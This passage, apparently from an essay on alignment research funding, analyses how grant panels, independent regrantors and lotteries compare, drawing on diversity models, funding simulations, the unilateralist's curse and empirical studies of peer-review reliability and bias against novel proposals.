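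Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. If every judge dismisses an entire approach, then p is zero for each project that uses it, and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero however many judges there are. A funder who wants such projects to have a chance needs judges with different views.

The risk of funding harmful projects is a reason to require more agreement among judges. If a bad project also does damage equal to its cost, a good one must be worth about 20 times its cost before a single yes should suffice. If the damage is five times the cost, the figure rises to 57. When a grant pays for six months of theoretical work, the worst outcome is probably six wasted months. It makes sense to require more agreement for a grant that might speed up dangerous capabilities.

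### Why variety can be worth paying for

The model so far assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on which others are funded. That's wrong if several projects are attempts at the same problem and one success would be enough.

Suppose a funder makes ten bets, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If the bets are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it's true, each bet has a 20 percent chance of success, and if it's false, they all fail. Each bet still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 45 percent. If the assumption has a 20 percent chance of being true, and each bet has a 50 percent chance of success when it is, the chance of at least one success drops to 20 percent.

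Independent bets can therefore be worth more as a group than bets that are individually more likely to succeed. Ten independent bets with a 6 percent chance each have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one success, slightly more than the ten 10 percent bets that share the fifty-fifty assumption. A panel that ranked all 20 bets by their individual chances would pick the ten that are less likely to produce a success.

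The argument depends on the first success being worth much more than the second. Each of the three 10 percent cases produces one success on average, so if ten successes would do ten times as much good as one, a funder who cares about the average result gains nothing from variety. Alignment research probably includes work of both kinds. One sound method for detecting deception in AI systems might make several other methods redundant, while each improvement to testing can add to the benefit of earlier ones.

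In 1990 the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher studied the same problem among scientists. He asked how a community should divide its members among rival methods, and showed that ambition can help. Suppose ten teams can choose between method A, with a 60 percent chance of working, and method B, with an independent 30 percent chance, and one team per method is enough to find out whether it works. If all ten teams choose A because it is more likely to work, the community has a 60 percent chance of success. If at least one team tries each method, the chance is 72 percent.

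Now suppose the teams want credit for a discovery, and those who use a successful method share the credit equally. With all ten teams on A, each can expect 6 percent of the credit, while a team that switches to B can expect 30 percent. Teams keep switching until about seven work on A and three on B, so competition for credit produces a mix that benefits the community.

Michael Strevens studied the priority rule, under which the first team to make a discovery gets all the credit. Repeating a discovery adds little, so it makes sense to reward only the first team. Kevin Zollman studied communication between researchers. If everyone sees every result at once, a good method whose early results happen to be poor may lose all its supporters. A community with fewer connections learns more slowly, but some of its members keep working on the method long enough to find out that it's good.

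It's uncertain whether rewards can maintain a useful mix of cautious and adventurous scientists in practice. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) cites work by Remco Heesen, who concluded that incentives were unlikely to sustain such a mix.

Ten regrantors who each back the project they consider most promising may all choose the same one. They have a reason to spread out only if they gain something by backing what others have neglected. The S-process gives them a reason by lowering the value of further money to a project that others have already funded. Constant discussion among grantmakers who know one another well corrects individual mistakes, but Zollman's work suggests that it can also make everyone give up on the same approach at the same time.

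### Avin's simulation of a central funder

In these models scientists choose their own projects, but in practice they need funding. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* therefore adds a funding body to a kind of simulation called an epistemic landscape. The landscape is a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each square is a possible research project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of what the project would discover. The grid has 100 hills, which are groups of valuable projects, and 50 scientists, who start in random places.

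Each scientist spends two to seven years on a project, adds its value to the community's total, and then applies to move to the highest neighbouring square. Applicants whose grants have ended compete with newcomers whom the program places at random. About one in five succeeds. The simulation runs for 50 years, and Avin compared five ways of choosing:

- The ideal funder knows the true height of every square and picks the highest. No real funder could do this.
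- The peer-review funder also picks the highest, but only from squares within two steps of past or present projects, because nobody can judge the rest.
- The lottery picks at random.
- The "old boys" rule renews every existing scientist and admits no one new.
- "Triage" gives half the grants to the best projects in the known area and the other half at random to projects outside it.

The landscape also changes as the scientists work. A finished project loses its remaining value, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. In some versions of the simulation, a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere.

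The choice of rule made little difference on small landscapes. It mattered a lot on landscapes of about 100 by 100 squares or more, where the lottery and triage often accumulated more value than peer review. With all three kinds of change included, the lottery and triage did about as well on large landscapes as the ideal funder, whose perfect knowledge of the current best projects helped little once discoveries had changed which projects were valuable.

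Peer review does badly in the simulation because it keeps scientists near hills they have already found, so its results depend on how far reviewers can see beyond existing work. On a 150-by-150 grid, the lottery did better than peer review when reviewers could see two or three steps, and triage did better even at four or five. Avin argues that two steps is realistic, partly because of a study in which reviewers gave much lower scores to proposals with mostly unfamiliar content.

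Peer review protected against poor individual projects better than a lottery did when the only change was that finished projects lost their value. With all three changes, this advantage mostly disappeared.

Some of the assumptions favor the lottery. All the scientists are equally able, so a panel gains nothing by spotting talent. Newcomers also land anywhere on the grid, which steadily supplies new ideas. Sakamoto points out that a newcomer usually trains in an existing laboratory and starts with ideas similar to that laboratory's. His own version has 20 scientists. Some of the money goes to the five who did best in the last period, and the rest goes either to five lottery winners or equally to all 20. When nobody came from other fields, equal shares did clearly better than the lottery except over a very short period. Lottery losers tended to leave, and their replacements started where someone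 was already working. Once more than about a fifth of newcomers came from outside, the two methods did about equally well, with the lottery slightly ahead. In both cases a mix of competitive and non-competitive money was usually best.

Sakamoto's objection applies especially to mentorship. A programme that places new researchers with established mentors will start most of them on topics close to existing work, no matter how it selects them. The programme can get more variety by recruiting people with different training or by adding mentors who work on other topics.

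Neither simulation compares a panel with a group of people who each have a budget. Avin's peer-review funder already combines what every scientist has seen, so each separate judge would know less than it does. Separate judges would explore more only if some of them knew about work the others had overlooked, or were willing to back projects they couldn't confidently judge. The simulations do support giving some money to projects other than those ranked highest under a shared view of the field, but a central funder could do that as well as a group of regrantors.

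### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each person act alone is most dangerous when one mistake can hurt everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for the world, any of whom can take some action without the others' consent. Each estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, the person who overestimates its value most is the most likely to take it.

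If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the polyarchy formula again. If five funders each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that it gets money is 41 percent. With 40 independent people, roughly the number of speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the chance would be 98.5 percent. If each of the 40 had only a 1 percent chance of making the mistake, it would still be 33 percent.

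One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse. If any member of a group can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides, so the group will turn down too many good projects. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's averaging has a milder form of this problem.

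Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their information before anybody acts, or hold a majority vote and respect the result. In the paper's calculations with five people, a vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. If people can't communicate, each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and act only if it still looks good. In an example where the errors are as large as the real differences between actions, two people should each require an estimated value of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

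*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* takes up this last point. It accepts the formal result but objects that the harm comes from people who ignore what others' inaction implies. Fully rational people would allow for it, much as Sah and Stiglitz's judges become stricter when they know that others have seen the same projects. The objection is correct, but applying it requires information that grantmakers often lack. In the three-judge example, a proposal that one judge likes has a 37 percent chance of being good if that judge knows nothing else, but under 10 percent if the judge knows that the other two have refused it. A regrantor who doesn't know who else has seen a proposal can't tell which figure to use.

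Another difficulty is that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied most of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes this, but replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a push toward it did some good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue against the earlier paper.

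The same question arises for alignment funding. If a few large funders already turn down most unusual projects, some independent grantmakers may bring the field closer to the right balance, even though each is subject to the curse. This argument is much stronger for projects that might be useless than for those that might be dangerous. A useless grant wastes only its budget, so the loss is modest even when the formula gives an alarming percentage.

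### The 2022 dispute over centralized grantmaking

The opening post of *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a spring 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that about a dozen people were responsible for granting hundreds of millions of dollars. It argued that these people, however able, couldn't know everything and had to rely on shortcuts, such as an applicant's impressive background or a recommendation from someone they knew. The author didn't object to the use of shortcuts, but worried that every grantmaker used the same ones.

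The post compared grantmakers to antivirus programs. Two programs that each catch the same 90 percent of viruses are no better than one, but two with unrelated weaknesses catch 99 percent. The author wanted to keep the central funders and add other methods, such as regranting, a rotation of grantmakers, and a way for other funders to look through existing applications. Lightcone Commons now does something close to the last of these.

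The first reply raised the unilateralist's curse, the concern that more independent funders would give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. Another commenter answered that central funders also make mistakes by refusing good projects, and that nobody could tell by reasoning alone which mistake was worse. Someone else doubted that central control offered much protection, because a determined founder in a fashionable field like AI could probably find a rich donor elsewhere.

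A defender of central funding pointed out that choosing grantees often depends on private information about people, which three to five close colleagues can discuss more easily than a hundred. This is an advantage for large grants to new organizations, but it matters less for a small grant to somebody whose work the regrantor already knows.

Decentralized funding can add many more bad projects than good ones, though another commenter expected the two to roughly cancel out. In the example with 20 good proposals out of 100, requiring a single yes instead of a majority adds 3.8 good projects and 35 bad ones. That can still be worthwhile, but only if the extra good projects are valuable enough to make up for the bad ones.

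The most useful replies questioned whether funders had to choose between deciding together and deciding alone. One suggested that the right kind of coordination could reduce the risks while keeping many of the benefits. Another described part of the original design of the EA Angel Group, a donor network. Members would agree not to fund anything they all thought might be harmful, but each could otherwise back projects that only they believed in, so they could share warnings and still make their own decisions.

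Based on the formulas, this could work well. If the five funders each have a 10 percent chance of missing the harm in a dangerous project and act separately, the project has a 41 percent chance of getting money. If they first share their judgments and drop any project that at least three of them consider harmful, the dangerous project survives only when three or more miss the harm, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. A harmless but unusual project that each funder has a 20 percent chance of liking still has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one backer.

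The number of objections needed to stop a project affects how many good projects are lost. Suppose each of the five funders has a 10 percent chance of wrongly seeing danger in a good project. If their errors are independent, requiring three objections will wrongly stop fewer than 1 percent of good projects, while requiring only one will stop 41 percent. In practice, the errors won't be fully independent, and a warning from a respected colleague may persuade others who would have judged differently. It would help if funders wrote down their own views before reading anyone else's, and if they shared only concerns about harm. A grantmaker who hears that three colleagues find a proposal dull may lose interest, and the project then loses the independent second chance that separate budgets were meant to provide.

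## How consistent are expert panels, and do their scores predict results?

The three judges in the earlier example each approved 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, but those rates were made up. Public funders of science have real data because they keep the scores that several reviewers give each application.

Researchers usually summarize such data as the reliability of a single reviewer, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. It equals the correlation between two independent reviewers' scores for the same application. A reliability of 1 means the two always agree, and 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other. The imaginary judges would have a reliability of about 0.15 if their errors followed a bell curve.

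Real reviewers do slightly better. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 90,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of earlier research, also reports figures of around 0.2. Some studies have found more agreement, including *Peer review of grant applications in biology and medicine*, which reports a reliability of 0.41 for 496 Swiss applications.

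Differences in how harshly reviewers score explain little of their disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted scores for each reviewer's general severity, disagreement fell by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement depended on which reviewer scored which application. Disagreement was about 15 percent higher among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject than among general panel members, perhaps because specialists notice more things to argue about.

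The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). The study collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers for 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The reviewers showed no agreement about which applications were better, or about how many weaknesses should worsen an application's score by one point.

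All 25 applications had eventually won funding, though, and studying only good applications can greatly lower measured reliability. Suppose that real differences in quality contribute 1 unit of variance to the scores and reviewers' errors contribute 2, so reliability is 1/3. If a researcher studies only good applications, whose quality varies a quarter as much, reliability falls to 0.25/2.25, or 0.11, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this effect in real data in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. Reliability was 0.37 for all 72 applications to a biomedical programme, but for the top fifth alone, an estimate of zero was quite plausible.

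Pier and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers struggle to rank good applications, but it doesn't mean that they can't tell good applications from bad ones. The difficulty is still a serious problem for a funder that can afford only one application in ten. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same imbalance. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for about 81 percent of the weaker applications but only about a third of the strongest. Erosheva and colleagues think that reviewers might do better if funders asked them to compare only the strongest applications, instead of scoring everything on one scale.

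### Two panels, one set of applications

Funders usually act on a panel's decision, which the panel reaches after discussion. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues studied the effect of this discussion in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017). They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and gave the panels overlapping selections from 25 cancer research applications. As at the NIH, three members of a panel scored each application in advance, the panel discussed the better-scoring half, and then everyone gave a final score.

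The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with several reviewers and missing scores. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if scores differ more than chance would predict.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
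| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but made them differ more between panels. One application began with an average score of 3.0 in two panels, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very high score. All three then changed their scores to 5, while the other panel's reviewers stayed at 3.

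The evidence that discussion makes panels disagree more is fairly weak, because only 12 applications reached discussion in more than one panel. There is stronger evidence that discussion fails to make them agree more. In 2012 Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, which scored the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. According to Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, the panels agreed no better after discussion than if each had averaged its members' earlier scores.

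Panel members who think they have reached a sound consensus may be mistaken. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that people can converge because they defer to a senior colleague or to whoever spoke first, without learning anything new about the application. Discussion can also change who gets funded. Wang cites a large study in which it moved about one in ten applications across the likely funding line, more often down than up.

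In an older experiment at the US National Science Foundation, new reviewers evaluated 75 proposals that had won funding and 75 that hadn't. The decision changed for 25 percent of them. Coin tosses would have changed about half, so the process was roughly midway between chance and perfect consistency. Another study compared two similar committees' ratings of 248 proposals using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.29 for the full ratings and 0.44 when the researchers sorted proposals into just two groups, "clearly fundable" and the rest.

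The best-known experiments of this kind come from machine learning, where many alignment researchers publish. In 2014, organizers of the NeurIPS conference, including Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which made different decisions on about 26 percent. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

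Most submissions were rejected by both committees, which keeps these disagreement rates low. Even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on only 37.5 percent. Both experiments implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organizers had repeated the process with other reviewers. Grant reviewers probably have a harder job, because they have to judge a plan instead of finished work.

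### Resampling the judges

Running a second panel is expensive, so Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) simulated one in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*. They used the scores that 45 panels of 7 to 13 members had given to 2,705 applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. For each application, they repeatedly drew a new set of scores at random from its panel's scores, so some members' scores could count more than once in a draw and others not at all. They then ranked the applications again and checked which ones still cleared the funding line.

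| Result across the simulated panels | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always funded | 255 | 9% |
| Sometimes funded | 788 | 29% |
| Never funded | 1,662 | 61% |

Of the 620 applications the council funded, 59 percent fell below the funding line in some of the simulations. In the least consistent panel, one application's rank varied from fifth best to last.

The "sometimes" group includes applications that crossed the line in only a few draws, which makes the process look more random than it was. But the method may also understate the randomness. Panel members scored each application after hearing two colleagues present it, so their scores weren't independent, and a new panel might have heard a very different presentation. Graves and colleagues expected that a real second panel would disagree more than their simulated ones.

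The panels were much more consistent about rejections. Of the 2,085 applications the council turned down, 80 percent failed in every simulation. Like the evidence from individual reviewers, this suggests that panels are better at screening out weak applications than at choosing among strong ones.

### How many reviewers are enough?

Averaging several independent scores cancels out some of the reviewers' errors. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

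R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Number of reviewers | If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The first few reviewers improve reliability the most. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, averaging four reviewers' scores raises it by 0.30 to 0.50, and adding eight more reviewers raises it by another 0.25 to 0.75. The Norwegian funders used an average of three to five reviews per application, which gave them reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers to reach 0.75, which researchers often treat as the standard for good reliability.

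Sorrell and colleagues (2018) found an earlier limit when they used 1,561 external reviews of 280 applications to predict a funding board's decisions. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful application had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Wang reports that it was 0.62 for a single reviewer and 0.75 for the average, with no material gain after the fourth reviewer. However, the board's decisions were presumably inconsistent too, and no number of reviewers can predict the random part of a decision, so the limit at four may be due as much to the board as to the reviewers.

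Graves and colleagues found that panels of 11 were still more consistent than panels of seven or nine. They estimated that each additional reliable decision from the larger panels would cost about A$18,500, or 3 percent of the average grant. The right number of reviewers therefore depends on the size of the grant. Taking up a dozen people's time is hard to justify for a grant of a few thousand dollars, but a dozen independent reviews would cost very little compared with a grant as large as the $160 million that Coefficient Giving awarded to Resolution.

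The formula also implies that a small difference in average scores is weak evidence that one application is better than another. Suppose each manager at the Long-Term Future Fund typically misjudges an application by 2 points on the fund's eleven-point scale. If five managers err independently, their average will typically be off by about 0.9 points, as much as the fund's threshold has varied (from 2.0 to 2.9).

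Averaging scores does not correct for blind spots that reviewers share, so researchers have to compare scores with results to find out whether reviewers are right as well as consistent.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded to test whether reviewers' scores add information beyond an applicant's record. A panel that simply favoured famous universities might also seem to predict success, so they controlled for applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions. With these controls, a score one standard deviation worse was still associated with about 15 percent fewer citations.

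Other researchers analyzed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* covers the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20 percent of applications. Among them, the score did little to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones.

Lauer and colleagues (2015) followed 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute to see which produced a paper among the top tenth for citations. Panel scores predicted this with an area under the curve of 0.52, meaning that if one grant produced such a paper and another didn't, the more successful grant had the better score 52 percent of the time. In a narrower study of 1,492 of the institute's grants, Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no steady relationship between scores and citations.

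These findings are compatible. Citations vary so much from one grant to the next that a 15 percent difference in the average, though real, gives a panel little help in guessing which of two applications will do better. Researchers can detect the relationship because they have data on more than 100,000 grants.

All these studies also make panels look worse at predicting results than they are, because they include only funded grants. Nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced. Suppose that scores and results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants. If a funder supports the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among the funded projects is only about 0.26. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* is based on only 227 funded applications out of 2,063.

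Funders' decisions also distort the comparison between scores and results. Funders sometimes support low-scoring applications, presumably ones they have some other reason to like. They also renegotiate projects after review, so the work that produces the citations may differ from the plan the panel scored.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, used a statistical model that accounts for the funding decision as well as the results. They found that evaluators' ability to predict depended on expertise, and that assessments by people who knew the proposal's specific area were predictive. This is surprising given the Norwegian finding that specialists disagree more. If both results hold generally, a funder that selects reviewers who tend to agree might end up with worse reviewers.

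Conference papers offer a way around the missing data, because researchers can still cite a rejected paper. Cortes and Lawrence traced the papers from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment seven years later. Rejected papers with higher scores got more citations, but scores and citations were not correlated among accepted papers. Wang studied later submissions to another machine learning conference and also found that rejected papers with higher average scores tended to get more citations.

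### Grants below the funding line

A 2009 US stimulus law gave the NIH a sudden increase in money. Its heart, lung and blood institute used some of it to fund 165 projects that scored below the usual funding line, while another 458 qualified in the normal way. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared the two groups. The projects below the line had shorter grants and smaller budgets, but their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others.

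This is the closest thing to direct evidence of what a panel's rejected applicants would have done with the money, but it has limits. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the groups were equal. Measuring impact per dollar may also have favoured the smaller grants, if the first dollars spent on a project do the most good. And the institute didn't fund its worst applications, so the result doesn't cover the bottom of the ranking.

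Comparisons with rejected applicants also suggest that panels left out many people who were as good as those they chose. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the best rejected applicants had publication records as strong as the winners'. In one, they had more citation impact than an equal number of winners. Some of those applicants may have found money elsewhere, so this doesn't show that funding made no difference to them.

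### How well this applies to alignment

Panels can recognize weak applications but have trouble ranking strong ones. This holds for medical grants in several countries and for machine learning papers, and it is probably the finding that applies best to alignment funding. If an alignment funder supports a quarter of its applicants and is about as consistent as NeurIPS, an equally competent second panel would choose roughly half of the grants differently. Luck therefore partly determines whether a good applicant near the cutoff succeeds in a single selection, like the one for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

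Alignment grantmakers have information that many of these reviewers lacked. Pier's team replaced the applicants' names with pseudonyms, while a manager at a small alignment fund may have worked with the applicant or can ask someone who has. This information should improve predictions somewhat, particularly for newcomers with few publications. But because grantmakers often rely on the same contacts, two alignment panels might well agree more than two NIH panels without being any more accurate.

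Alignment funders could measure their consistency with little extra work, because some already have the data. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund collect a score from each manager, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has every recommender's marginal value functions. To measure agreement properly, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund would need its managers to score applications before they read the principal investigator's assessment.

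Having a second panel review the same applications would be a better test. The overlap between SFF and Lightspeed in 2023 came close, but it covered only four organizations, too few for a general estimate. SFF could give a sample of its applications to six more recommenders for 30 hours each, which would take 180 hours of skilled work. The field is so short of grantmakers that this is a lot of time, though it is small for a process that recommended $63 million in 2026.

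Testing whether the scores predict good research would be much harder. Citations are a poor measure of success in alignment. A method that an AI company quietly adopts may get few citations, a well-cited paper may mostly help make AI systems more capable, and a careful demonstration that an approach fails can save other people years of work even if few papers cite it. Funders could ask experts to rate finished projects instead, but those experts would disagree too, and in a small field many of them would have advised on the original grants.

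The samples are also small. Suppose a fund follows up 100 grants and judges ten of them to be clear successes. Even if its scores did not predict success at all, the area under the curve could easily fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. The fund would need to pool its records with other funders', or wait many years, to tell good judgement from luck.

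## Do panels pass over unusual research, and does one strong supporter's vote recover it?

When reviewers disagree at random, a funder can make better decisions by averaging more of their scores. Averaging doesn't help if reviewers share a dislike of unusual research, because the average will reflect it too. A funder who suspects this could let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of the panel. But that only works if reviewers split over unusual proposals, because if they all mark a proposal down, there is no enthusiast to overrule the others.

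### How reviewers score unfamiliar proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested whether reviewers pass over unusual research, using a US medical school's competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease, which drew 150 short proposals. The researchers gave 142 accomplished medical scientists, from inside and outside the field, 15 randomly assigned proposals each. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, and scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10.

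A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at low levels, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored clearly worse. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel. In *Evaluating Novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017) argue that panels choosing research and development projects behave similarly, rewarding some novelty but selecting against too much.

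The researchers assigned evaluators at random, but they couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were. Although they controlled for the applicants' publications and many features of the proposals, they couldn't rule out that the most novel ideas really were worse on average.

Boudreau and colleagues could be more confident about the effect of expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, and the closest scored about one point below the most distant. (Wang's paper cites this experiment for the opposite finding.) Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. If so, a funder that sends some applications to specialists and others to generalists will tend to disadvantage the ones specialists review, unless it adjusts the scores.

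The most novel proposals got lower scores, but evaluators disagreed about them no more than about the others. A novel proposal is therefore less likely to have even one strong supporter. Suppose five reviewers score an ordinary proposal, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.7. That is about the spread left in this experiment after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. The chance that at least one reviewer gives the proposal 9 or more is 18 percent. For a novel proposal that reviewers mark down by one point on average, the chance would fall to 5 percent. If they also disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 2.7, it would rise to 30 percent.

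Other work suggests that reviewers do split over some unusual proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging scores works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get high ratings from every evaluator. Wang cites an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers read mock reviews and gave more widely varying scores to the riskier projects. But a risky project isn't necessarily novel, and a lone supporter may be easier to find for a risky project than for a novel one.

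### What reviewers do with each other's scores

In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, described earlier, a chair's remark during discussion led three reviewers to worsen their scores. Discussion might also let an enthusiast win the others over. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether criticism generally has more influence than praise. In two medical research competitions, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals between them. Most then saw made-up scores presented as other reviewers' and could change their own.

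Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, on scales of 1 to 8 or 1 to 9, compared with those who saw similar scores. Evaluators who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. In their explanations, evaluators who had seen lower scores focused on the proposal's weaknesses, while those who had seen higher or similar scores more often wrote that they trusted their first judgement or agreed with the others.

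Part of this gap comes from the study's design. Evaluators who had given a proposal a very high score could only see lower scores, and had a lot of room to lower their own. Among evaluators who started in the middle of the scale and could have seen either, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.63 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.56. The gap widened to 0.66 against 0.50 when the researchers compared evaluators who had started from the same score. So criticism does seem to have more influence than praise, but perhaps by less than the overall figures imply.

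In 160 cases, the made-up scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Evaluators lowered their score in 40 of these cases and raised it in 14. Under the revised scores, four of the top ten proposals in one competition and two of the top five in the other would have lost their places.

Lane and colleagues didn't measure how novel or risky the proposals were, so applying their findings to unusual research is an inference, though a reasonable one if unusual proposals have more obvious weaknesses, such as missing preliminary data. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where managers see a colleague's assessment before scoring, a low first score may lower later scores more than a high one would raise them.

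### Finished papers do better than plans

Journals, by contrast, seem more likely to accept unusual work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examines about 27,300 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It counts a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32 percent of manuscripts overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

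Most of this preference for novelty came from editors. Outside reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty, and they didn't disagree more about novel manuscripts than about conventional ones. At the biology journal *Cell*, when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors were 18 percentage points more likely to accept the most novel manuscripts than the least novel ones. But journals also favored manuscripts with mostly conventional references, and the most successful manuscripts generally combined a conventional base with a few unusual elements.

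About half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected are missing from the data, and the researchers mostly had to measure novelty from the version that was eventually published, in *Cell* or elsewhere. Still, the results make it hard to believe that scientists simply dislike new ideas.

A model by Gross and Bergstrom, which Teplitskiy and colleagues find convincing, offers an explanation. An idea can surprise people only if they doubted it beforehand. Researchers can answer those doubts with results in a finished paper, but grant applicants have no results yet, so even fair-minded reviewers may turn down a proposal and later welcome the paper.

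Alignment funders mostly judge plans, so the medical school experiment is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the journal data. Neither study found that reviewers disagreed more about novel work.

### What the Howard Hughes comparison can show

A funder can also encourage unusual research through the terms of its grants. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US non-profit, gives biologists long-term support and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 investigators the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mainly on standard NIH grants.

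| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it supports | A person | A project with defined deliverables |
| Usual length | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Changing direction | Encouraged | Limited between funding cycles |
| If renewal fails | Two more years of support while winding down | No comparable guarantee |

The researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the Howard Hughes investigators before their appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that the appointment led to 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent for citations. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics became newer and changed more, as one would expect of people taking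 bigger risks.

The two groups' output took four or five years to diverge. Most investigators had their first review by the institute at about that point, and it was lenient. About 15 percent lost their appointment at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second, and only the second review's outcome depended noticeably on what they had achieved. A funder that required strong results after two years might have ended many of these projects before they succeeded.

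The study doesn't show that individuals choose better than panels, because juries of senior scientists picked both groups, judging people rather than projects in both cases. It compares two sets of terms under similar kinds of central selection, so any effect it found probably has little to do with who made the selections. The institute did, however, leave one important decision to the investigators, who could choose what to work on once appointed.

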